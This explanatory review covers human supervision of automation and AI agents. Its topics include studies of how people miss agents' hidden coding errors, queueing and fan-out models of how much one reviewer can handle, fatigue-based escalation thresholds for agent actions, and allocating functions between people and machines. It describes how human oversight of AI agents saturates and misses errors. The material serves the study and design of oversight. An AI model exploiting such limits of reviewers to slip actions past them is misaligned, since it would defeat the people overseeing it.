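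For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface and linked them to the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. When people found an error, they took an average of 271 seconds with the old interface and 230 with the new. When they missed one, their confidence in their mistaken judgment averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the old interface and 4.8 with the new.

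The accuracy figures combine missed errors with false alarms, in which people reject correct answers, but signal detection theory separates them. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose with the new interface only because people rejected two fewer correct answers. With only 12 participants, even the differences in speed and confidence are uncertain.

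In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed in more detail how people miss errors. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it visibly failed a test, and in two it passed the available tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. People found and repaired 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. The next table shows how far their checks went.

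| Stage reached | Tasks with a hidden defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks with usable results | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Repaired the defect | 26 |

People repaired the other two defects after a general check or by reading the code. The largest drop was from checking something to checking something relevant. In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

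Neither Senders's model nor Lijo's predicts this loss. Both treat attention mainly as a matter of time, and Lijo's assumes that more checking steadily increases the chance of finding an error. But people who keep running tests that cannot reveal the defect will not find it, however long they spend. People spent longer on the tasks in which they repaired the defect, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, although some of that time may have gone into the repair. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

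Confidence was also a poor guide to whether people had found the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many participants had never produced any evidence of the defect, so nothing they saw gave them a reason to doubt the code. A simple signal detection model would predict more doubt when the evidence is weak.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Lijo's model predicts more checking when people believe errors are more common. It does not explain why one success would cancel the effect, since a single correct result should hardly change a reasonable estimate of how often the agent fails. The result is tentative because only six people had the task in between,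 and overall people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

These detection rates may not carry over to everyday work. Half the answers in the final browser study were wrong, and two-thirds of the programming tasks began with faulty code. If errors are much rarer at work, signal detection theory predicts that people will adopt a stricter criterion for rejecting a result and miss a larger share of the errors. But people may also check more carefully when a mistake has real consequences. One participant in the programming study said the tasks felt unimportant and did not seem to need much effort.

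Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, studied errors that arose naturally. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three X-ray experiments on thin films of nanoparticles, totaling more than 50 hours. The researchers then used AI models and the complete message record to trace who had introduced, noticed and fixed each error. Agent errors caught by the scientist accounted for 18%, 8% and 18% of corrections in the three experiments. The agents made most of the other corrections, including many to their own mistakes.

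The scientist's contribution was more valuable than its share suggests, because the agents' checks had missed some of these errors. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. The scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still fell on a grid spaced at 0.05 millimetres, and another agent then found and corrected the fault in the program. The scientist noticed the fault by comparing the result with the purpose of the measurements, which no model of how often a supervisor looks would have predicted.

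The percentages are shares of the errors that someone corrected, so they do not measure how likely the scientist was to notice an error. The record cannot include errors that everyone missed, so the 18% could be the same whether the scientist and the agents together caught nearly all the errors or missed most of them.

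## Can a model say how much one person can supervise?

A supervisor who would notice a fault in one machine may miss it when watching ten. Employers therefore have to decide how many machines one person should run, or how many decisions an AI agent may refer to one reviewer in an hour. Researchers have looked for such limits by measuring how hard operators work and by calculating how long a machine waits for the operator's attention.

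### Why measures of workload disagree

An operator who is performing well may still be close to overload. Two pilots may fly equally well even though one has attention to spare and the other could not handle another request. In 1983 the National Research Council reported that the US Air Force was preparing specifications for mental workload because it believed that measuring workload would reveal a coming breakdown sooner than measuring performance would. The Council described three main methods for measuring workload.

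Aircraft manufacturers used task timelines to estimate workload. An analyst lists everything the operator has to do and how long each task takes. If ten minutes of flight contain seven minutes of tasks, the load is 70%. This works before anyone has built the cockpit, but it measures only what the job demands, regardless of who or what does it.

Workload ratings record how loaded operators feel. Some scales have separate ratings for the share of time a person is busy, the complexity of the thinking and the emotional stress, because one can be high while the others are low. The Council objected that people misjudge their own limits. Some pilots think they can sustain more effort than they actually can.

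In the secondary-task method, the operator does the main job and uses any remaining attention for a second task, such as saying random numbers aloud or following a dot with a small joystick. Better performance on the second task implies that the main job takes less attention. But the second task may draw attention away from the main job, and a crew in real flight may ignore it.

These methods can disagree because they measure different things: what the job demands, how it feels and how much capacity it leaves spare. The spare capacity also depends on which secondary task is used. In 1976 the psychologist Wickens was among the first to propose that tasks do not all compete for a single pool of attention. On a timeline, a supervisor who reads logs for seven minutes out of ten has the same 70% load as one who talks on the radio for seven, but the first may find it easy to repeat numbers aloud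 while the second cannot.

It is also unclear whether the lightest workload is bad. *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management* (Sheridan, 1983) summarises a study in which William Verplank used simulated driving to look for an ideal workload between boredom and fatigue. He did not find one, and average performance was best when nothing disturbed the car.

### The operator as a server in a queue

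Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the operator like a clerk at a counter. Machines send requests at random, independent times, and the operator deals with them one by one in order of arrival. In the simplest model, the time each request takes also varies randomly, with many short requests and a few long ones. The average wait before the operator starts on a request is then

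W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time a request takes and ρ, the utilisation, is the share of the operator's time that requests fill. If requests take five minutes on average, the formula gives these results:

| Requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit |

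Increasing the rate from 10 requests an hour to 11 more than doubles the wait. An operator cannot save idle time for a busy period, so a queue that forms when there is little slack takes a long time to clear. The formula gives a maximum number of requests only after someone decides how long a request may wait. If the average wait must not exceed 15 minutes, the limit is nine requests an hour.

The predicted wait depends heavily on how much the requests vary in duration, so a designer who knows only the average duration cannot predict it. If every request took exactly five minutes, the average wait at 10 requests an hour would be half as long, 12.5 minutes. If the average stayed at five minutes but a few long requests raised the standard deviation to ten minutes, the average wait would be 62.5 minutes.

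Requests from a failing plant are not independent either. In the loss-of-coolant accident that the National Research Council described, one fault would set off hundreds of alarms in a minute. Much smaller bursts also lengthen the wait. If the same 10 requests an hour arrive in bursts of five, averaging two bursts an hour, the average wait rises from 25 minutes to 85.

Operators may also respond to a long queue by working faster. At 11 requests an hour, cutting the average time per request from five minutes to four reduces the average wait from 55 minutes to 11. But in Lijo's model of checking, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, the shorter check lowers the chance of finding it from 63% to 55%. A manager who watches only the queue would not notice the additional missed errors.

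### Planning under load

A pilot who attends to one task for too long may lose the chance to act on another. Sheridan and Tulga's *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks* describes an experiment that reproduced this time pressure on a screen. Blocks in three rows moved towards a deadline and disappeared when they reached it. A block's height showed its importance, and its width showed the work remaining. A block became narrower while a person held the cursor on it, and the person earned more for working on taller blocks.

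In the basic version, a new block appeared in each row every 20 seconds on average, needed five seconds of work, and took 50 seconds to reach the deadline. Together, the rows required an average of 15 seconds of work every 20 seconds, a load of 75%, and the three participants earned 93% of the available value. They earned 80% when blocks arrived often enough to raise the load to 100%, and 65% when each block took twice as long to clear, which raised the load to 150%. When the blocks moved two and a half times as fast, the load stayed at 75% and earnings fell only to 89%.

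Sheridan and Tulga compared people's choices with those of a computer program. Each time a block appeared, the program worked out the best sequence for all the blocks on the screen and took the first step. The researchers could make it give less weight to later steps. When all the blocks were there from the start, the program did best if it gave later steps full weight. When new blocks kept arriving, it did slightly better if it gave later steps a little less weight.

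Sheridan and Tulga concluded that a busy person who keeps getting new tasks with short deadlines "should not plan too far ahead" and should mostly do the most important task first. Suppose a minor task is about to expire and an important one can wait a few seconds. A plan to complete both would start with the minor one. If another important task then appears, there may not be time for both important tasks, whereas someone who had started with the first important task could have finished it and moved on to the new one. Planning ahead helps more when there is more time and there are fewer surprises. Their advice rests on a small difference in the program's score, and the blocks showed their importance and duration exactly, which real requests seldom do.

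In the full study, Tulga and Sheridan (1980) also asked people to rate their workload. According to Sheridan, the ratings rose with the load while people could keep up and fell once they couldn't, as though people cared less as their performance got worse. A low rating can therefore come from an operator who has little to do or from one who has stopped trying to keep up.

In a related experiment by Bahman Daryanian, three people compared 27 versions of the task. Their ratings closely followed how often blocks appeared, but not how long each block took to clear. On a timeline, doubling the time per block doubles the load, so an analyst could rank the same jobs differently with a timeline than with these ratings.

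### How many machines can one person run?

Engineers who design teams of robots use a simpler calculation. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and the interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it ready to run alone again:

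fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to five others like it while it runs, which makes the fan-out six.

Interaction time is hard to observe because an operator may be thinking about one robot while looking at another. Olsen and Wood therefore measured the fan-out and how long the robots stayed active, then calculated the interaction effort from the equation. This is practical for comparing designs, but the same measurements cannot also be used to test whether the equation is right.

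Six machines would take up all of this operator's time, because each needs 2 minutes out of every 12. The operator could attend to all six without delay only if they needed attention exactly in turn. If the running and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, a standard queueing model for a fixed group of machines gives an average wait of 2.8 minutes each time a machine needs attention.

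Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the calculation. Their subject was one operator controlling several uncrewed aircraft, and they identified three sources of delay. The operator has to work out what an aircraft needs and respond, the aircraft may have to wait while the operator deals with others, and the operator may not realise that it needs attention at all. In simplified form, the corrected formula is

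fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting, the example gives 10/3 + 1, or about four machines instead of six. However, the waiting time grows with the number of machines. For four machines, the queueing model gives an average wait of 1.3 minutes. With that wait, the corrected formula still gives about four machines, so the two calculations agree in this example.

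Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of waiting with simulated aircraft. One arrangement was highly automated "management by exception", in which the system acts unless the operator objects. This should remove most queueing and interaction, but aircraft could still wait because the operator had lost track of the situation, and the predicted capacity was 36% lower than without any waiting. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, had studied automation as a way to shorten waits. The later result suggests a limit to that approach, consistent with Bainbridge's warning about operators who mostly watch.

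Fan-out also depends on how the machines' tasks are related. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that robots perform independent tasks. Two aircraft searching the same area have dependent tasks, because a discovery by one may require new instructions for both. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, considered neglect time and interaction time too crude to describe such teams.

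In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) says that the older fan-out models are often inaccurate and too optimistic. One reason is that their variables mix the robot's ability with the operator's behaviour. For example, a long neglect time may mean that the robot works well alone or that the operator was too busy to attend to it. The models also assume that the operator deals with one machine at a time, so they do not cover a single command to a whole group.

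Even an accurate maximum may be a poor target. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several operators sharing a set of robots, and their simulations suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. The queueing table is consistent with this, since filling the last few percent of an operator's time adds the most waiting.

### A reviewer who gets tired

AI agents can generate requests far faster than machines that a person has to restart by hand. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A common safeguard is to escalate risky actions, which means pausing the agent until a person approves or rejects them. Escalating every action may be less safe than it seems.

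Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues against this with a model in which reviewing wears the reviewer out. The model starts with a "guard", a program that gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets an action through if its score is below a threshold and escalates it otherwise. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

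where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose a dangerous action is the 45th to reach the reviewer. If the guard had let 25 earlier harmless actions through unreviewed, the dangerous one would have been the 20th, and the reviewer would certainly have caught it. Raising the threshold spares the reviewer's attention, but it also lets some dangerous actions through unreviewed. Turan varied the threshold to find the best balance.

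| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan measured the guard's scores on 125 proposed actions by coding agents, such as installing software or deleting files, and deliberately included many difficult cases. Turan also labelled each action as safe, needing approval or forbidden. To test how much these labels depend on judgement, Turan had a language model, rather than human reviewers, label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the "pragmatic" role and 45 in the "cautious" role.

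Turan assumed how the reviewer tires, choosing the capacity, the rate of decline and the 20% minimum. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from assuming that the reviewer gets steadily worse. The model's reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, although real reviewers make mistakes when fresh and can take breaks. Turan therefore relies on the shape of the result, not the percentages.

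The order of the reviews matters too. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding harmless ones at the end would not cause more misses, and escalating everything would be the safest policy in the model. The argument against escalating everything applies when the reviewer must review actions in the order they arrive, as often happens when an agent cannot continue without an answer.

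Other work supports selective review for different reasons. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, model a system that accepts cases with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to a person. In their simulations, widening the range of scores sent to a person eventually brings almost no benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test in which escalating selected cases improved detection by about 15 percent over reviewing every case, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

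A false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high. If agents take 2,000 harmless actions an hour, that rate produces 20 unnecessary review requests an hour. A reviewer who needs five minutes for each can handle only 12 an hour.

### How much of an agent's work needs review?

An employer can also start from the reliability a job requires and work back to the amount of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this for 16 AI systems that audited medical records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence as a percentage. If the confidence was below a threshold, the case went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

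reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

The researchers used 375 cases to choose the threshold that required the least human review for each system, and another 375 to check that it worked. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%.

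Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers accepted from Sonnet 5 without review were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Both arrangements exceeded the target, with estimated reliabilities of 86% for Sonnet 5 and 83% for GPT-5.4, because the researchers allowed a safety margin and required 95% statistical confidence.

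The exact shares of cases sent to review are less informative than they look. Systems tend to report confidence in a few round numbers, so a small change in the threshold can send a large group of cases to review. Of two other systems with identical accuracy, the one with the better confidence signal needed more review (61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9%) because it had no suitable threshold closer to the target.

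Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received, however many there were, and then repeated the calculation with other success rates. No human reviewed any of these cases for the study.

| Assumed success rate of reviewers | Review needed for GPT-5.4 | Review needed for Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
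| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The gap between the two AI systems almost disappears with perfect reviewers but grows to 27 percentage points with weaker ones. The comparison therefore depends on how well people review, which the study did not measure.

The gap could greatly affect how long cases wait for review. Suppose 28 audits arrive each hour and one person reviews the doubtful ones, taking five minutes each on average. GPT-5.4 would send that person about 11 cases an hour and Sonnet 5 about 8.3. Under the simple queueing assumptions, the average wait would be 54 minutes with GPT-5.4 and 11 minutes with Sonnet 5, so a third more cases would make the wait almost five times as long.

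Five minutes may be too short for the cases that matter most. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically became visible two-thirds of a run later. A person called in when the failure appeared would have to search a long record for its cause. One early error could also lead to several requests for help, so those requests would not be independent. The study did not time human reviewers, so it does not show how much longer such cases would take.

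The assumption of a constant success rate could fail at the same time. Suppose the reviewer with 11 cases an hour starts to hurry, and their success rate falls from 90% to 80%. To meet the same reliability target, GPT-5.4 would have to send 68.8% of its cases, or about 19 an hour, to someone who can handle 12 at five minutes each. Working faster would clear the queue but could lower the success rate again. To find a workload that avoids this cycle, an employer needs to know how reviewers' accuracy changes with the number of cases they handle. Turan proposes a study of human reviewers to measure this, and Chatrath and colleagues also call for measuring reviewers' performance directly.

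## Can functions be divided between human and machine by calculation?

Any estimate of how much one reviewer can handle assumes that someone has already decided which cases go to a person. Engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding whether the human or the machine does each task. They have based this choice on lists of abilities, expected costs, and models that reassign tasks while the system is running.

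### Fitts's list and Jordan's objection

In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council considered how to divide the work in a future air traffic control system. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited its report, which compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day. Engineers still refer to the comparison as Fitts's list. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces it, in substance as follows:

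| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint lights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
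| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The committee warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do, and parts of the left-hand column are now out of date because computers can recognise faces and generalise from examples. The committee also thought that people were poor monitors and suggested that machines should generally monitor people, but designers of supervisory control mostly had people monitor machines.

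Inagaki describes two other traditional rules. Under one, engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, the practice Bainbridge criticised. Under the other, they automate a task only if a machine costs less than hiring someone. Neither rule takes account of whether the remaining tasks make a sensible job, and operators may not know which tasks are still theirs.

In 1963, Jordan objected to comparing people with machines at all. He argued that the comparison forces an engineer to describe both in the same terms, such as speed, force and accuracy, which are terms for machines. Once an engineer can describe a task that exactly, it should be possible to build a machine that does it better, so anyone who applies the comparison consistently will end up removing the human from the system. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable.

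The argument moves too quickly from measuring how well people do a task to knowing how they do it. An engineer can count how often drivers correctly follow a traffic officer's gestures without knowing how to build a machine that follows them. But Jordan's conclusion does not depend on this step. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, discusses the airliner that lost its engines in 2009 and came down in the Hudson River. The captain decided to land on the water instead of trying to reach an airport, while the flight computers trimmed the aircraft, calculated the best gliding speed and adjusted its pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain by hand. Comparing the captain and the computers at each task would not show how much each depended on the other.

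Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, wanted to throw out the comparison but keep the facts about what people and machines do best. Cummings uses such facts differently, combining Rasmussen's skills, rules and knowledge with the degree of uncertainty in the task. Skill-based work is a good candidate for automation if uncertainty is low and the sensors are reliable. Driverless mining trucks meet these conditions so well that they wore ruts in the road by repeating exactly the same path, and their programmers had to add variation. Rule-based work such as planning a route suits a computer until something happens that the rules don't cover, such as an accident ahead. Knowledge-based work under great uncertainty belongs mainly to people. This ordering helps an engineer think about a design, but it has no unit of uncertainty, so it doesn't define the point at which a task should pass between person and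 machine.

### Comparing expected costs

Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed a way to calculate that point in 2000, for tasks in which either a human or a machine must detect failures. They used the same quantities as signal detection theory, with separate error rates for the human and the machine. If correct decisions cost nothing, the comparison is between two values of

expected cost per check = p × m × Cₘ + (1 − p) × f × C_f

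where p is the base rate of failures, m the share of failures missed, f the share of normal checks that cause a false alarm, and Cₘ and C_f the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 1,000 and a false alarm a penalty of 10. The human misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal checks. The machine misses 2% of failures but raises a false alarm on 15% of normal checks. The last column of the table covers the case where both watch and either can raise the alarm, assuming their errors are independent.

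| Base rate of failures | Human alone | Machine alone | Both, either can raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.20 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| 2% | 2.20 | 1.87 | 1.68 |

At a base rate of 1%, the human costs less than the machine. Doubling the base rate doubles the cost of misses but hardly changes the cost of false alarms, which favours the machine because it misses fewer failures. The two cost the same at a base rate of about 1.6%. This result could not be derived from a list of abilities, because neither the human nor the machine is better at detecting failures in general.

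A designer who knows only that the base rate lies between 1% and 2% cannot tell which option is cheaper, but the wrong choice would cost at most about 0.49 per check. Uncertainty about the cost of a miss is more serious. At a base rate of 1%, the machine becomes cheaper if a miss costs more than about 1,600 rather than the assumed 1,000, and people may disagree by far more than that about the cost of an injury or a wrongful refusal.

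The last column illustrates Jordan's point about complementarity. At a base rate of 2%, the pair does better than either alone, since a failure goes undetected only if both miss it. A method that only compares a human with a machine would overlook this arrangement. But the figures leave out the operator's wages, and the assumption of independent errors is doubtful when the operator knows that the machine is also monitoring.

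The calculation also needs error rates that designers seldom have. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's complaint that Fitts's list requires context-dependent data and that "these data are mostly unavailable". The human miss rate also depends on context, and may differ between a quiet afternoon and the end of a night shift.

### Letting the allocation change with the situation

If the best choice depends on conditions, a fixed allocation will sometimes be wrong. Inagaki therefore argues that designers should decide "who does what and when". Airline pilots already work this way. They usually control the aircraft's direction and height during take-off, often hand both to the automation while cruising, and may take one back for the landing. If a designer had to assign these two functions permanently, none of the four possible allocations would be practical.

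Moving tasks between human and machine is useful only if it follows a sensible criterion. Inagaki gives the example of pilots who have prepared for an automatic landing when a change in the wind leads a controller to send them to another runway. The new runway has no equipment for automatic landings, and the approach crosses mountains. The pilots have to fly manually just when their work is most stressful. Adaptive automation, by contrast, reallocates tasks to maintain safety or performance, or to keep the operator's workload manageable.

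A designer can use three kinds of trigger to shift functions between human and machine. The simplest is an event, such as an engine failure, that is likely to overload anyone. This is easy to program but does not account for differences between operators. The second is a change in the operator's own condition, which sensors can track through signals such as heart rate or pupil size. Glenn Wilson, a contributor to *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), considers such signals especially useful when operators mainly monitor, because their behaviour then reveals little. But operators may dislike being watched, and the measurement may come too late to prevent the overload. The third is a prediction of overload from a model of the operator, which could come earlier but is only as accurate as the model's fit to that person.

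Someone or something must also have the authority to make the switch. Many designers hold that the human should always have the final say. William Rouse objected that a person with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it. In one experiment that Inagaki reviews, people managed a set of resources more efficiently when they could decide when to automate another task. But in another, automation started by the computer worked better when workload changed abruptly. Tired people were also less likely to switch the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

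Inagaki concluded that qualitative arguments could not settle who should have authority, and analysed mathematically a case in which an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. Above it, there may not be enough runway left, so the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to brake. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

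The analysis compares the expected losses from each possible decision after an alert sounds. Inagaki proved that, under the model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the choice depends on the situation.

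A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Suppose that one alert in five is false. The computer stops the aircraft after every alert, and an unnecessary stop carries a penalty of 10, so the computer's expected penalty is 0.2 × 10, or 2. The pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates over one real failure in ten. At low speed, a late decision carries a penalty of only 5 because plenty of runway remains, so the pilot's expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.1 × 5, or 0.4. Close to V1, a late decision carries a penalty of 100, and the pilot's expected penalty rises to 8. The pilot is therefore the better decision-maker at low speed, but the computer is better a few seconds later, near V1, although their error rates have not changed.

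Designers could reduce the pilot's hesitation instead of transferring authority. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should stop if it appears before V1 and go if it appears after, so the pilot has to interpret it under extreme time pressure. Inagaki showed that if pilots are to keep authority throughout, the display must support the decision directly, for example with "Go" or "Abort". But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between human and computer.

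Changing the allocation can itself cause problems. Inagaki cites an experiment in which a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. A more dangerous problem arises when the operator's goal conflicts with what the machine is set to do. Before an Airbus crashed at Nagoya in 1994, the pilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away, then tried to descend without cancelling it correctly. The autopilot counteracted the pilot's force on the controls as if it were a disturbance, and the pilot pushed harder.

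### Trust and self-confidence

Even the best calculated allocation has no effect if the operator switches the machine off. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied this choice with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and the researchers introduced faults. Participants also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

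Trust fell when faults occurred and recovered gradually. People generally used the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and otherwise controlled the plant by hand. They also differed in their overall preference for automatic or manual control.

Operators can therefore override the calculated choice even when they have the facts of the plant right. At a base rate of 2% in the example above, a designer would choose the machine over the human. An operator who trusts the machine moderately but is very confident in their own judgment will take over anyway, which raises the expected cost from 1.87 to 2.20 per check. At a base rate of 1%, an operator with little self-confidence may leave the machine in control when the designer would choose the human. Lee and Moray recommended that designers help operators match their trust to the automation's abilities and their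 self-confidence to their own. Sheridan had tried to measure the same kind of calibration in operators' expectations of a plant.

Adaptive automation makes such trust harder to achieve. Inagaki uses Lee and Moray's distinction between trust in a machine's purpose, in its consistent performance and in the process by which it works. Operators may readily accept that an adaptive system exists to help them, but they have more trouble forming stable expectations of it when it behaves differently in two situations that look alike.

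The danger arises, for example, in a car that automatically keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. If another car cuts in, the driver may assume that the system has detected it and wait for the system to brake. If the system is still following the original car, neither the driver nor the system brakes for the new one. Inagaki recommends that designers list every combination of the vehicle the system is following and the one the driver thinks it is following, then work out how each could lead to a collision. The display should show which vehicle the system has detected. Whether drivers trust the system accurately depends partly on the information the designer gives them.

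### Do higher levels of automation make failures worse?

Researchers can use Sheridan and Verplank's levels, together with the four stages of work, to ask whether more automation has predictable effects. They usually expect that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but operators know less about what is happening and cope worse when the automation fails. Christopher Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder.

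In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. But it also harmed situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. A designer could therefore automate the analysis fully but be cautious about automating the choice of what to do.

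However, the trade-off is not inevitable. In a section of Hancock and colleagues, Wickens calls the conventional account elegant but perhaps too simple. Wickens and colleagues reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation did not necessarily make people respond worse to failures. Clear displays and training in how the automation works might protect operators from the loss. In one experiment with a remotely controlled vehicle, sounds and visual signals that alerted operators to changes in the automation improved performance and reduced the loss of awareness. If displays can reduce this loss, the level of automation alone is not enough to predict how an operator will handle a failure.

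Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the trade-off more directly. They tested professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find the pattern that laboratory studies had led them to expect. They questioned whether the levels were a useful basis for designing automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had found no effect of the degree of automation but had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

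The dispute is about what a fair test requires. More automation must improve routine performance, and the automation must then fail in a way that forces the operator to take over. If either condition is missing, it is not surprising to find no trade-off. But Jamieson and Skraaning's result still weakens the case for applying the laboratory findings directly to control rooms. Professional operators have years of training, a crew and many sources of information besides the automation, all of which most laboratory participants lack. The meta-analysis supports a warning about automating decisions, but not a formula for how much worse a particular crew will perform at a particular level of automation.

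The best level of automation also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki describes a simulation of a tube break in a nuclear plant's steam generator, in which researchers compared three levels for one part of the emergency procedure. The work took the least time at level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator objects in time, but the operator's workload was lowest at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator.

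Sheridan wrote that people had taken the scale's published levels more seriously than expected. Cummings notes that nobody intended them as rigid design criteria, but credits them with giving engineers a language for discussing rival designs. A US committee on air traffic control used the levels in this way, to make its options clear enough to debate, and then relied on its members' judgment to choose. According to Sheridan, whom Inagaki quotes, the committee decided "after much debate" that computers should gather and analyse most of the information, but that controllers should keep most decisions.

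### What substitution leaves out

All these methods assume that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the job. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject this assumption. They argue that calculating "who does what" cannot work because "the real effects of automation are qualitative". Automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who should do each task, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

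For example, the anaesthetic teams that Cook and Woods observed had the extra task of rearranging the screen, which nobody could have predicted by subtracting the automated functions from the teams' old job.

The objection also affects the expected-value calculation. The human's 10% miss rate comes from a person monitoring alone, who may look less often once a machine is monitoring too. At a base rate of 2%, if the person misses more than about 58% of the failures that the machine misses and still raises as many false alarms, the pair has a worse expected value than the machine alone. The experiments on complacency by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh make such a decline in detection plausible.

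But the example also shows why Dekker and Woods go too far in rejecting quantitative allocation. An experiment can measure whether the person misses 10% or 60% of failures after the change, and the result determines whether to keep the arrangement. Their argument only rules out applying numbers from the old job to the new one. Effects that nobody thought to measure, such as the extra work of preparing a screen, are a more lasting difficulty, and the best way to discover them is to watch people use the system.

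### When should a person take control back from an AI agent?
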